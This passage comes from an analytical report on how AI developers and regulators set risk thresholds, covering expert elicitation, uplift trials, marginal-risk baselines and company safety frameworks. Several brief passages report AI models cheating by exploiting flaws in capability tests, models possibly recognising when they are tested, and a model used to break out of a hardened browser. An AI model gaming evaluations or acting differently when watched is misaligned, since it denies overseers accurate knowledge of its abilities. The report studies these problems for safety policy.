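Lorenz and Fritz also found a misunderstanding that could easily have gone unnoticed. When they repeated the ransomware study, the briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question concerned the payment among victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts began with the average over all victims,

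0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000.

The simulated experts' estimates were too low by a factor of more than three before they had considered AI. The researchers found the problem by reading each simulated expert's reasoning, and fixed it with clearer wording. The pilot showed that human experts misread questions too, and asking them again is more expensive.

Agreement within a panel of AI-simulated experts is weak evidence that the panel is right. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's views, the average difference between experts running on the same AI model fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, while the difference between the same expert running on two models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. Most of the convergence was therefore among experts that shared the same training and probably overlooked the same things.

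### A laboratory trial of one input

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring uplift in an experiment. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They assigned 153 novices laboratory work involving skills useful for both legitimate research and making weapons, and gave some of them access to mid-2025 AI models.

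The success rate was 5.2% for novices with AI and 6.6% for those without it. If the groups were about the same size, four people succeeded with AI and five without. A statistical model that pooled the results of the separate tasks produced an estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having somewhat reduced the novices' chances of success or having more than doubled them.

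The researchers ran the trial carefully, registering their plans and statistical analysis in advance and having independent judges assess the results. The main difficulty was that hardly anyone succeeded. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

Even an imprecise result can be enough for a decision. Take the invented attack that would kill 1,000 people, with one attempt every two years and a 0.01% chance of success without AI. If a model multiplies that chance by 1.4, it adds

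0.5 × (0.014% − 0.01%) = 0.002%, or 0.2 in 10,000 a year.

That is well within a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the true factor were 2.62, the top of the interval, the model would add about 0.8 in 10,000, still within the limit.

But suppose the attack consists of five laboratory steps, and the model makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The chance of completing all five rises by a factor of about 5.4 (1.4⁵), and the model adds 2.2 in 10,000 to the risk. If it makes each step 2.62 times as likely to succeed, it adds about 60 in 10,000. The same measurement can therefore put the model on either side of the limit, depending on how analysts think an attack works. The trial can't show which view is right, whether terrorists would resemble its volunteers, or how much later models would help.

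The result is also a problem for advocates of tiers. Frontier models had already outperformed experts on benchmarks that test laboratory planning and troubleshooting, yet novices who used such models didn't clearly do better in a real laboratory. A developer that relied on the benchmarks alone could have greatly overestimated how useful its model was to novices.

### Capability tests are uncertain too

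In June 2026, METR estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. If a developer had required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would have depended on the scoring rule.

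It isn't obvious how to score an attempt in which a model exploits a flaw in the test. There is a good case for counting it as a failure, because the model hasn't done the task. But finding and exploiting the flaw also takes skill, and that skill may be more worrying than the one the test was meant to measure.

This kind of uncertainty is easier to deal with than the uncertainty in a risk estimate. A developer can specify in advance how it will score cheating, so that everyone can apply the same rule, but it can't specify how many terrorists will want to use its model. A time horizon also summarises performance over many tasks, whereas a tier may depend on one ability. OpenAI's testers showed that GPT-6 Astra could be used to break out of a hardened browser, and that finding doesn't depend on a scoring rule.

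Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. Caputo and colleagues point out that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that models may recognise when someone is testing them, and that developers may game benchmarks or leave out unfavourable results. Tests are therefore more trustworthy when they find a dangerous ability than when they don't, but a developer that wants to avoid safeguards needs a test that doesn't find one.

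Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than half. Once models solve all of them, the score can't distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Neither can a risk estimate that uses the score as its main evidence, so the problem affects numerical limits as well as qualitative tiers.

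Some developers have chosen quantities that lie between a test score and an estimate of harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects several examples. Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack. Meta's framework refers to software flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. OpenAI's first framework proposed a threshold of more than doubling the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but the company later dropped it for reasons that aren't known.

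These quantities are more closely related to harm than a puzzle score is, and researchers could measure at least some of them in trials without guessing how many criminals there are. For cybersecurity, they may be the most practical choice while risk estimates remain so uncertain, although they don't show how much damage to expect.

### When the range includes the limit

Suppose analysts estimate that a model has a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. They are 90% confident that the true figure is between about 0.4 and 11 in 10,000, a range that includes the limit. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-four chance that the true figure is within the limit.

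A limit of "no more than 1 in 10,000" can't settle a decision unless it specifies which figure from the risk estimate must meet it. That figure could be the median, which is as likely to be too high as too low, the mean, which is higher because a few very bad possibilities pull it up, or the upper end of the range. The choice matters in practice. When the human experts in the nine-attack study estimated ransomware damage, the mean was above the entire range containing the middle half of the results.

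The table shows the results for the invented model with safeguards of different strengths. It assumes that safeguards reduce the risk in proportion to their strength and that the top of the range stays thirty times the bottom. All risks are per 10,000 years.

| Share of the risk that safeguards remove | Median | Mean | Upper end of the range | Passes a limit of 1 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3.4 | 11 | Nothing |
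| 60% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.4 | The median |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 | The median and mean |
| 92% | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.9 | All three |

Two regulators could set the same limit and impose very different requirements, depending on whether they apply it to the median, mean or upper end of the risk estimate. The developer's safeguards would have to remove 50% of the risk to meet the limit on the median, 71% on the mean, and 91% on the upper end.

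The median is hard to defend. Suppose an analyst thinks a model's yearly risk of causing a disaster is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, with equal probability. The overall chance of a disaster next year is the mean of the two, about 1 in 2,000. The median, taken on a logarithmic scale, would be 1 in 10,000, which understates the risk by a factor of five. The mean is the natural choice for anyone who cares about expected deaths, but it depends heavily on the worst possibilities, which experts find hardest to estimate. Using the upper end of the range adds a margin for error but would block some models that are safe.

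Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require upper bounds on risk, while rougher estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to improve first. Most current risk models are closer to lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen. If the modelled scenarios alone exceed the limit, so does the total risk, but if they fall below it, the missing scenarios might still push the total over. Until risk models are more complete, an estimate could reasonably be grounds for stopping a release but not for allowing one. Analysts would still have to avoid overstating the risk from the scenarios they included, for instance by ignoring safeguards.

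A thirtyfold range matters only when it includes the limit, which in this example happens when the median is between about 0.2 and 5.5 in 10,000. Otherwise the verdict is the same whichever statistic the rule uses. Numbers would therefore work well if the risk from most models were far above or far below the limit. But a company that knows the limit has a commercial reason to build the most capable model that will pass, so many of the models a regulator sees could be close to it.

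### The temptation to estimate low

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler and colleagues, warns that a company near its limit has a reason to produce low estimates. The company could do so without falsifying anything. It could choose experts who share the second pilot group's doubts about hacking puzzles, or use simulated experts, who in the ransomware study expected a much smaller increase in damage. It could leave out a scenario because the evidence is poor. Each choice would be defensible, and an outsider who saw only the final number wouldn't know the company had made it.

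A company could also claim to be more certain than it is. If the analysts in the example reported a tenfold range instead of a thirtyfold one, with the same median, the safeguards would need to be only 84% effective, rather than 91%, for the upper end to pass. A rule based on upper bounds is therefore more cautious only if someone checks the width of the range. Murray and colleagues found that experts differ greatly in how they express uncertainty. Some gave wide ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, while others were just as confident when almost everyone disagreed with them.

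One remedy is to fix the method before anyone knows the result, as Hong and colleagues did for their trial. A developer could register its scenarios, its method of choosing experts and its rule for combining their answers before it tests the model. It could still choose a favourable method at the start, but it couldn't try several and report the lowest risk estimate.

Another option is to have someone other than the company supply some of the inputs. Caputo and colleagues propose that government AI institutes provide information about the wider threat, which they can judge better than a developer can. If an institute supplied the number of groups interested in a biological attack, a developer couldn't stay below a risk threshold by assuming there were fewer. This would work alongside Koessler and colleagues' proposal to have different assessors estimate different steps.

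Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. Full publication would let critics test whether changing an assumption changes the verdict, but a detailed model of a biological attack could also help someone carry one out. A regulator could see the whole calculation while the public saw the result, the range and the assumptions that matter most. The public would have to trust the regulator but would no longer depend entirely on the company.

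### What would settle the dispute

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues say that AI risk modelling has no equivalent check, because the catastrophes it concerns haven't happened and records of near misses are poor.

A few years without a disaster would tell us little about the risk. Suppose one team puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 99.9% under the first estimate and 90% under the second, so a decade without one would barely help to decide between them.

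Analysts could build a forecasting record on more frequent events instead. Each year they could forecast the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals, the share that succeed and the average loss, then publish how accurate the forecasts were. If a team's 90% ranges contained the true value only 60% of the time, a regulator would know to widen them. Accurate ransomware forecasts wouldn't prove that a team could estimate the risk of a pandemic, but a regulator would have little reason to trust a team's estimates of rarer events if its ransomware forecasts were poor.

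Such a record needs better data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests replacing its assumed figures with surveys of victims, insurance claims, records of ransom payments and data from security software. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimates of the damage from an attack often differ between sources, and that the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI played a part. They also expect data on attacks without AI to become harder to find as criminals adopt it for routine work. Governments that want to measure uplift later would benefit from collecting this information now, while there are still attacks without AI to compare against.

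Agreement between independent teams would also help. Jackson and colleagues argue that estimates deserve more confidence when risk models with different assumptions produce similar results. Teams that disagree about the total damage might still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. That agreement would be enough for some decisions, but not for enforcing a limit.

The teams aren't very independent. Fritz tested the simulated experts and also co-wrote the study of nine cyberattacks. Murray, Papadatos and Wisakanto all helped write Jackson and colleagues' review of the field. This overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't make the work wrong, but agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had written them.

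A better test would have several unconnected teams estimate the risk of the same kind of disaster from the same AI system, using the same description of its safeguards and without conferring. If their estimates were within a factor of three of each other, a regulator could enforce a limit with a margin of roughly that size, though the teams might still share a mistake. If the estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, a limit could decide only extreme cases. Researchers could test tiers the same way, by asking unconnected evaluators which tier the system belongs in and whether its safeguards are sufficient. If the evaluators agreed about the tier but not about the safeguards, tiers would be more reliable than numerical limits for deciding when a model needs safeguards, but not for deciding whether it is safe to release.

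## What should count against a limit

Two teams that agree on every probability could still disagree about whether a model is within its limit if they count different risks. Suppose two companies each adopt a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. One applies the limit to all its models and all kinds of disaster combined. The other applies it separately to each combination of four models and five kinds of disaster, which could allow a total risk of almost 20 in 10,000 a year. Companies that use qualitative tiers face the same choices.

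### Which harms

American rules for rocket launches show why regulators need to choose a limit's scope and level together. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler and colleagues, launch operators used to face separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and the pressure wave from an explosion. To simplify licensing, the FAA replaced these in 2016 with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

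The old limits allowed a total of 90 in a million, so the new figure permits only slightly more risk, even though it is more than three times as high as each old limit. If the FAA had kept the figure of 30 for the combined limit, it would have cut the permitted risk by two-thirds without appearing to change anything. Combining the limits also allows some launches that the old limits would have barred. For example, a launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 10 from each of the other two hazards would have failed the old debris limit, but its total of 70 is within the new limit.

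Koessler and colleagues conclude that a limit covering fewer harms should be stricter, because those harms are a smaller part of the total risk. This matters for AI because company frameworks omit many harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority address harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. Several developers added harmful manipulation or misalignment in 2025. If a company keeps a numerical limit the same but changes which harms count against it, adding a harm makes the limit stricter and removing one relaxes it.

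Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for a much wider scope in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They worry that a narrow focus on catastrophic misuse lets companies ignore harms that build up gradually. One of their thresholds concerns AI systems that could displace so many workers that large groups would have no means to live unless governments intervened, for example with a basic income.

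A wider scope gives a fuller picture of the harm, but nobody has a common unit for deaths, lost jobs and discrimination. Raman and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by describing a separate threshold for each risk in words. They also accept that the response should depend on the risk. A company might have to halt a model that helps people make weapons, but only restrict where customers can use one that spreads misinformation.

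### Which causes

Someone also has to decide how directly a model must contribute to a harm for it to count. Koessler and colleagues start from a legal test, which a model meets if the harm would not have happened without it. On its own, this test covers too much. If a teenager learned chemistry from a chatbot and used it to make a poison 15 years later, the chatbot might well meet the test.

One proposal is that a limit could cover only first-order effects. It would count harm to users and harm by malicious users, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Raman and colleagues would include those workers. This disagreement is about what developers are responsible for, so more research on employment wouldn't settle it.

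Koessler and colleagues grant that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its producers to be responsible for all of them, but reply that courts face the same difficulty and still decide which harms a producer is responsible for. They think the case for holding the developer to a limit is strongest when a single event could do great damage and no downstream company could be held accountable instead. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans can be held accountable for discriminating against its customers, but there is usually no such company between a developer and a terrorist who uses its model.

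The boundary between developer and customer is often unclear. Ziosi and colleagues point out that customers modify frontier models and build them into other products, and that some companies both develop models and sell services based on them. Without an agreed rule, the developer and the customer might each assume that a harm counts against the other's limit.

### Over what period

A limit also has to state the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues note that 12 months would fit companies' yearly planning, but a terrorist group might take several years to build a biological weapon. If a limit covered only harm within a year of a model's release, an attack in the third year wouldn't count.

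A limit that renews each year can also let risk build up over time. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and the model adds 0.4 in 10,000 to the risk of a disaster every year for ten years. It never exceeds a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, but over the decade it adds about 4 in 10,000. The developer can't withdraw the model, because people have already downloaded the weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model if the risk turns out to be higher than it thought, so a yearly limit suits it better. For open models, a regulator could instead limit the total risk over the years people are likely to use them.

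### Total or added risk

A limit can apply to the total risk or only to the marginal risk, the amount a model adds to a baseline. For dangers that existed before AI, marginal risk makes more sense. In the invented hospital example, criminals do $20 million of damage a year without AI. If a regulator limited total damage to $15 million, no developer could release any model, even one that refused every request for help with hacking. A limit on added damage would allow that model, and would also give credit to a model that reduced the damage by helping hospitals fix their security flaws.

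Murray and colleagues take this approach in their study of nine cyberattacks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from GovAI, where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, calls marginal risk a generally sensible measure that is usually easier to estimate than total risk.

Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be an absolute amount, not a percentage. If heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year in some country and sharks kill ten, a 5% increase means 5,000 more heart attack deaths a year but only one more shark death every two years.

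Losing control of an AI system is different because, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes, there is no baseline risk without AI, so the first system that could escape human control accounts for all of the risk.

### Choosing a baseline

Anthropic uses the world at an earlier date as its baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* also lists human performance and the company's own previous model as possible baselines, and some companies now use their rivals' models. The choice of baseline can affect the measured risk more than the model does. If 35% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a new model's help, the increase attributed to the model depends on the success rate used as the baseline.

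| Baseline | Novices who succeed | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search alone | 10% | 25 percentage points |
| The best models of 2023 | 15% | 20 points |
| The company's previous model | 30% | 5 points |
| The best rival model | 34% | 1 point |

A company could call the same model a large step towards a weapon or a negligible one, depending on whether the baseline it compares the model with includes existing AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

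There is a reasonable argument for taking rivals' models into account. If anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model, a company that withholds its own prevents almost no harm and deprives people of its benefits. For the same reason, some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones.

A limit on the risk each model adds can let the total risk keep growing, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a limit allows a model to add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a disaster, and ten successive releases each add 0.9 in 10,000. Each release is within the limit, but together they add 9 in 10,000.

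| Release | Added since the previous release | Added since before the first release | Passes with a moving baseline | Passes with a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 | Yes | No |

Every release passes with a moving baseline, but together they add

10 × 0.9 = 9 in 10,000,

or nine times the limit, to within rounding. If five companies made two releases each, none of them would have added more than 1.8 in 10,000, and each could blame the others for the rest.

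Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem, the same danger that the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". They mention a European transport rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, that also compares new systems with existing ones but requires each new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. The limit in the example instead lets every new model add some risk, and because older models usually stay in use, these risks can accumulate.

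Raman and colleagues call comparison with existing models a "slippery slope". They accept that it can help measure what a particular release adds, but say developers shouldn't rely on it alone. They object most strongly when a developer uses its previous open model to justify the next one, because it can't withdraw either model.

A fixed baseline stops the ratchet, but in the example it would block the second release while the first model stayed on the market, even though holding back the second would prevent only half of the added risk. A fairer rule would let the second company release its model if the two companies reduced their combined risk to 1 in 10,000, for example by strengthening the safeguards on both models. This would work only if both models were closed and somebody had authority over both companies.

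Analysts would also have to keep estimating what attackers could do today without AI. They couldn't reuse figures from 2023, because hospitals may have improved their defences since then for unrelated reasons. The estimate will become less certain each year, though a regulator could limit the problem by having every company use the same one.

### When everyone's contribution looks small

Marginal risk can also mislead when several companies could each cause the same disaster. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the concept an excuse for building dangerous systems. It compares AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Few people would excuse the laboratory because other laboratories were equally careless.

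In the discussion below the post, one comment argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be no more than three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply imagines three developers that are each 80% likely to cause a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 99.2%.

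Without one of the developers, the chance would be

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%.

Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The three contributions add up to less than 10 points, although the catastrophe is almost certain. This gap nearly disappears when the risks are small. If three developers each pose a risk of 1 in 10,000, their contributions add up to almost exactly the total. Marginal risk is therefore most misleading when the risks are high, which is also when a limit matters most.

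Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem with forecasts. If companies are allowed to include models they expect rivals to release, each could behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

### One model, one developer or the whole industry

A limit on each model is the easiest to apply, since the developer already assesses models one at a time. But a company could double its allowance by selling two specialised models instead of one general one. A limit on each developer prevents this. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to company frameworks, quotes a version of xAI's policy that requires the company to judge whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is acceptable.

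Only a limit on the whole industry would cap the public's total risk. Suppose a government allows a total risk of 10 in 10,000 a year and divides it equally among five developers, so each gets 2 in 10,000. If a sixth company enters the market, the government must reduce each share to about 1.7 in 10,000, turn the newcomer away or accept more risk. It could also auction the shares, which would favour rich companies, or give larger shares to companies whose products seem most useful.

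A company can't apply an industry-wide limit on its own, because it doesn't know how dangerous its rivals' unreleased models are. Caputo and colleagues also point out that different companies' systems might interact to cause unforeseen harm, which assessing each company alone would miss. As a practical first step, developers could report their estimates to a regulator in the same units and against the same baseline. The regulator could then roughly estimate the total risk before deciding how to divide it.

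### How much margin for error

Every limit will block some safe models or let through some dangerous ones, depending on how strict it is. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm would be more serious or harder to reverse. They cite a Dutch nuclear limit that requires an accident to be a hundred times less likely if it would kill ten times as many people. The yearly chance can be at most 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000.

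Raman and colleagues build their margin into their capability thresholds. They advise developers to act when a model gives "substantial" help, before the help becomes "severe". For instance, a developer might set its threshold halfway between the performance of a novice and that of an expert. If the danger is that a model could copy itself to other computers, the threshold should be several steps short of that ability. Developers should still investigate smaller increases in capability, but Raman and colleagues wouldn't treat every detectable increase as intolerable, because that would punish companies for running sensitive tests.

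For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, they provisionally suggest that a model is too dangerous if it raises an attacker's chance of success at any stage by 25 percentage points. How cautious this is depends on how likely the attacker was to complete that stage without the model. The invented biological attack used earlier has one attempt every two years and a 0.01% chance of success. If the model raises the chance of completing one stage from 25% to 50%, the whole attack becomes twice as likely to succeed, and the model adds a risk of 0.5 in 10,000 a year. If it raises the chance from 5% to 30%, the attack becomes six times as likely to succeed, and the model adds 2.5 in 10,000 a year. The threshold treats both cases alike, although only the second exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. For a single stage, it would be better to measure how many times more likely the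 model makes success.

Raman and colleagues also want some thresholds to apply regardless of safeguards, because attackers could easily get around almost all of them in early 2025, when the paper was written. This is still sensible for open models, whose users can remove the safeguards. It seems too strict for closed models now that developers can monitor accounts and block far more requests, though a developer should still assume that some attacks will get through.

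Margins can multiply without anyone intending it. Suppose analysts report the upper end of their range, which is 5.5 times their median estimate. The developer doubles that figure to allow for scenarios it left out, and the regulator has already set the limit at half the risk it would really accept. The combined margin is

5.5 × 2 × 2 = 22.

A margin of 22 might be right for a pandemic, but somebody should choose it deliberately. The analysts, the developer and the regulator could also make the opposite mistake, each leaving out a margin, assuming someone else has included one.

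### Whether benefits can offset harm

A company that holds back a model also holds back its benefits. If the model would have helped doctors save 1,000 lives a year, a limit based only on the deaths it might cause leaves out those lives. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count in principle, but they think benefits are even harder to estimate than risks because they are spread widely and often can't be traced to one model. They recommend that regulators concentrate on harm until measurement improves.

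Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works badly when uncertainty is high and many of the effects have no price. They describe one alternative, which is to test each option against many possible futures, as planners do for climate and disaster risks. A gradual release might not be the best choice in any of those futures, but it could be acceptable in most.

A deeper objection is that the people who gain from AI are often not the people who bear its risks. Suppose the model that saves 1,000 lives a year in rich countries also leads to 100 deaths a year from cyberattacks on hospitals in poor ones. It saves 900 lives on balance, but the patients in the poorer hospitals get none of the benefit, and nobody asked whether they accept the risk. Raman and colleagues similarly argue that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic elsewhere.

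People who favour weighing benefits can reply that 900 more people would die each year without the model, and that those people matter as much as the hospital patients. Governments also accept some unequal risks, for example when they build a motorway through a village. But a government that does this has usually consulted the residents and can compensate them, whereas an AI company may have no dealings with the people it endangers.

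Regulators can reduce the conflict without resolving it. They could cap the risk to any group regardless of the benefits to others, much as British nuclear operators must meet an upper limit whatever it costs. They could also require a developer to give vulnerable hospitals early access to the model so that they can repair their systems. Some of the people who bear the risk would then also benefit.

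Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should consider benefits when they set a limit, even if nobody may later use those benefits as a reason to exceed it. Ruling out that later use seems right, because a company that could appeal to benefits at release would nearly always find some. Raman and colleagues go further and say no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. That is reasonable for outcomes such as a pandemic, but any limit above zero still allows some chance of one. Someone has to decide how small that chance should be, and the answer will depend partly on what society would give up to reduce it further.

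### Technical and political choices

Caputo and colleagues think governments and the public should decide how much risk society accepts, although companies have much of the technical expertise. Experts can investigate part of each choice, but they can't settle the rest with evidence.

| Choice | Technical question | Political question |
|---|---|---|
| Harms and causes | How could the model contribute to harm? | Which harms matter, and which are the developer's responsibility? |
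| Period | How long would an attack take to prepare? | How much weight should later harm get? |
| Baseline | What could attackers do without the model? | Does a rival's dangerous model excuse another one? |
| Coverage | How do the risks from different models combine? | How should companies share the permitted risk? |
| Margin | How wrong could the estimate be? | Is it worse to block a safe model or release a dangerous one? |
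| Benefits | How large are they, and who receives them? | Can one group's gain justify another group's risk? |

Technical staff can easily make the political choices by accident. An analyst might compare a new model with the previous one only because the company has good data on both, and so adopt a moving baseline that nobody discussed.

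## The case for developers setting their own thresholds, and their record

For now, AI companies make most of these choices themselves, including the political ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published one and METR explained the idea in a primer. Developers argue that they are still best placed to set thresholds, and some of their arguments are strong. But each company profits from the releases that its thresholds could delay, and several have since loosened their frameworks.

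### What developers know that others don't

An unreleased model runs only on its developer's computers, so outsiders can test it only if the developer lets them. Developers can also test versions that nobody else should have. In its hacking tests in July 2026, OpenAI used models with "reduced cyber refusals", which show what a model could do for an attacker who got past its training to refuse. The company's staff know which safeguards are ready and where they have failed before.

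A company can revise a threshold much faster than a legislature can amend a law. In April 2026, Anthropic removed the ambiguity in its threshold for automated research by publishing a new version, whereas Britain took six years to settle its nuclear limits. Speed matters because evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of biological uplift, and reports that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

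Separate frameworks also let companies try different approaches. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks for SaferAI and found good practices at some unexpected companies. Naver, a South Korean internet company, repeats its tests every three months or whenever a model's performance rises sixfold. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to a yearly external audit. xAI's framework is the only one of the twelve with a published risk model, which describes five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. An early law might have prescribed a single approach and prevented some of these ideas from appearing.

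Experiments help most if companies copy the ones that work, and so far they mostly haven't. The median framework scored 18% on SaferAI's criteria, while a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% (the paper's abstract gives 51%).

Anthropic says writing its own thresholds changed its behaviour. Its policy required stronger safeguards once a model could help people with limited resources make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, Anthropic developed classifiers and applied the full ASL-3 protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later began to require them. This is Anthropic's own account, and it might have built the classifiers anyway. Still, governments adopted an idea that companies had already tried, which is roughly what supporters of self-regulation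 hope will happen.

These arguments make a good case for letting developers test models and propose thresholds, but a weaker case for letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. Knowing a model well helps a company estimate the chance of a disaster, but it gives the company no special authority to decide what risk of death other people should bear. Developers can also share their access with outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to do so.

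### The conflict of interest

A company that sets its own threshold also measures its model, judges the result and earns money if the model passes. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of enabling attacks that would do $50 billion of damage, and six more weeks of work on safeguards would remove that chance. Waiting would spare the public an expected

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million.

If a delay costs a company $300 million in lost sales but prevents an expected $500 million in damage, waiting is better overall. But if the courts would make the company pay for only a tenth of the damage, waiting saves the company an expected $50 million and costs it $300 million.

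The people running the company may care about much more than this sum. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays an argument that caring isn't enough, because training runs cost billions and a developer needs investors and suppliers of computing power to carry them out. If those backers won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, even a company that began with good intentions has to act as if it only wanted profit.

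Other high-risk industries try to separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it. Stelling and colleagues found little such separation in AI frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can decide without its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews test results and safeguards. Under the Anthropic policy they graded, the chief executive and one other officer made the final decision. Some checks exist, such as the OpenAI board's power to reverse its leaders' decisions. But seven of the twelve frameworks don't mention internal auditors of AI risk, and no company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

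A conflict of interest can affect a threshold in several ways, and an outsider would need different evidence to notice each one. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example | What an outsider needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the level too high | The company requires safeguards once a model makes an attack five times as likely to succeed, although the public would accept no more than three times | An estimate of the risk at the threshold |
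| Leaving risks out | The company sets thresholds for weapons but none for mass manipulation | Somebody else's list of risks |
| Reading evidence generously | Tests suggest that the model makes an attack two to four times as likely to succeed, and the company reports "about twice" | The test results |
| Changing the rule when it binds | The company raises its threshold from three times to five shortly before a release | Both versions, with dates and reasons |

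Publishing a framework helps outsiders notice a missing risk or a changed rule. To judge whether the company is interpreting its rules leniently, they also need evidence that it usually keeps private.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues checked each framework against 65 criteria, weighted by importance. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern the process, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. A practice that a company doesn't mention scores 0% and an exemplary one scores 100%. Saying that a company "will" do something earns more than saying it "may". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed it.

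Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept, and nine scored below 10%. Meta did best, with 22%, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI scored 13%. It specifies the harm as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped.

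Almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind got 10% because its framework mentions published research and information shared in industry forums. Britain's nuclear regulators, by contrast, consulted the public on their limits.

The low scores for risk tolerance partly reflect a disagreement about method. SaferAI based its criteria on its own proposal for numerical limits, so it marks down companies that deliberately chose verbal tiers. The finding about consultation is harder to dismiss, because a company could consult the public about a tier as easily as about a number.

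SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI's grades measure promises, which companies may not keep. xAI, for example, had promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Anthropic's grade is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced with a weaker one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at companies' conduct as well as their promises. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, including their record of incidents and their treatment of whistleblowers. Seven experts graded each company, and no company averaged more than a C+.

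| Company | SaferAI: overall | SaferAI: stated risk tolerance | Future of Life Institute: overall | Future of Life Institute: safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | C | C+ |
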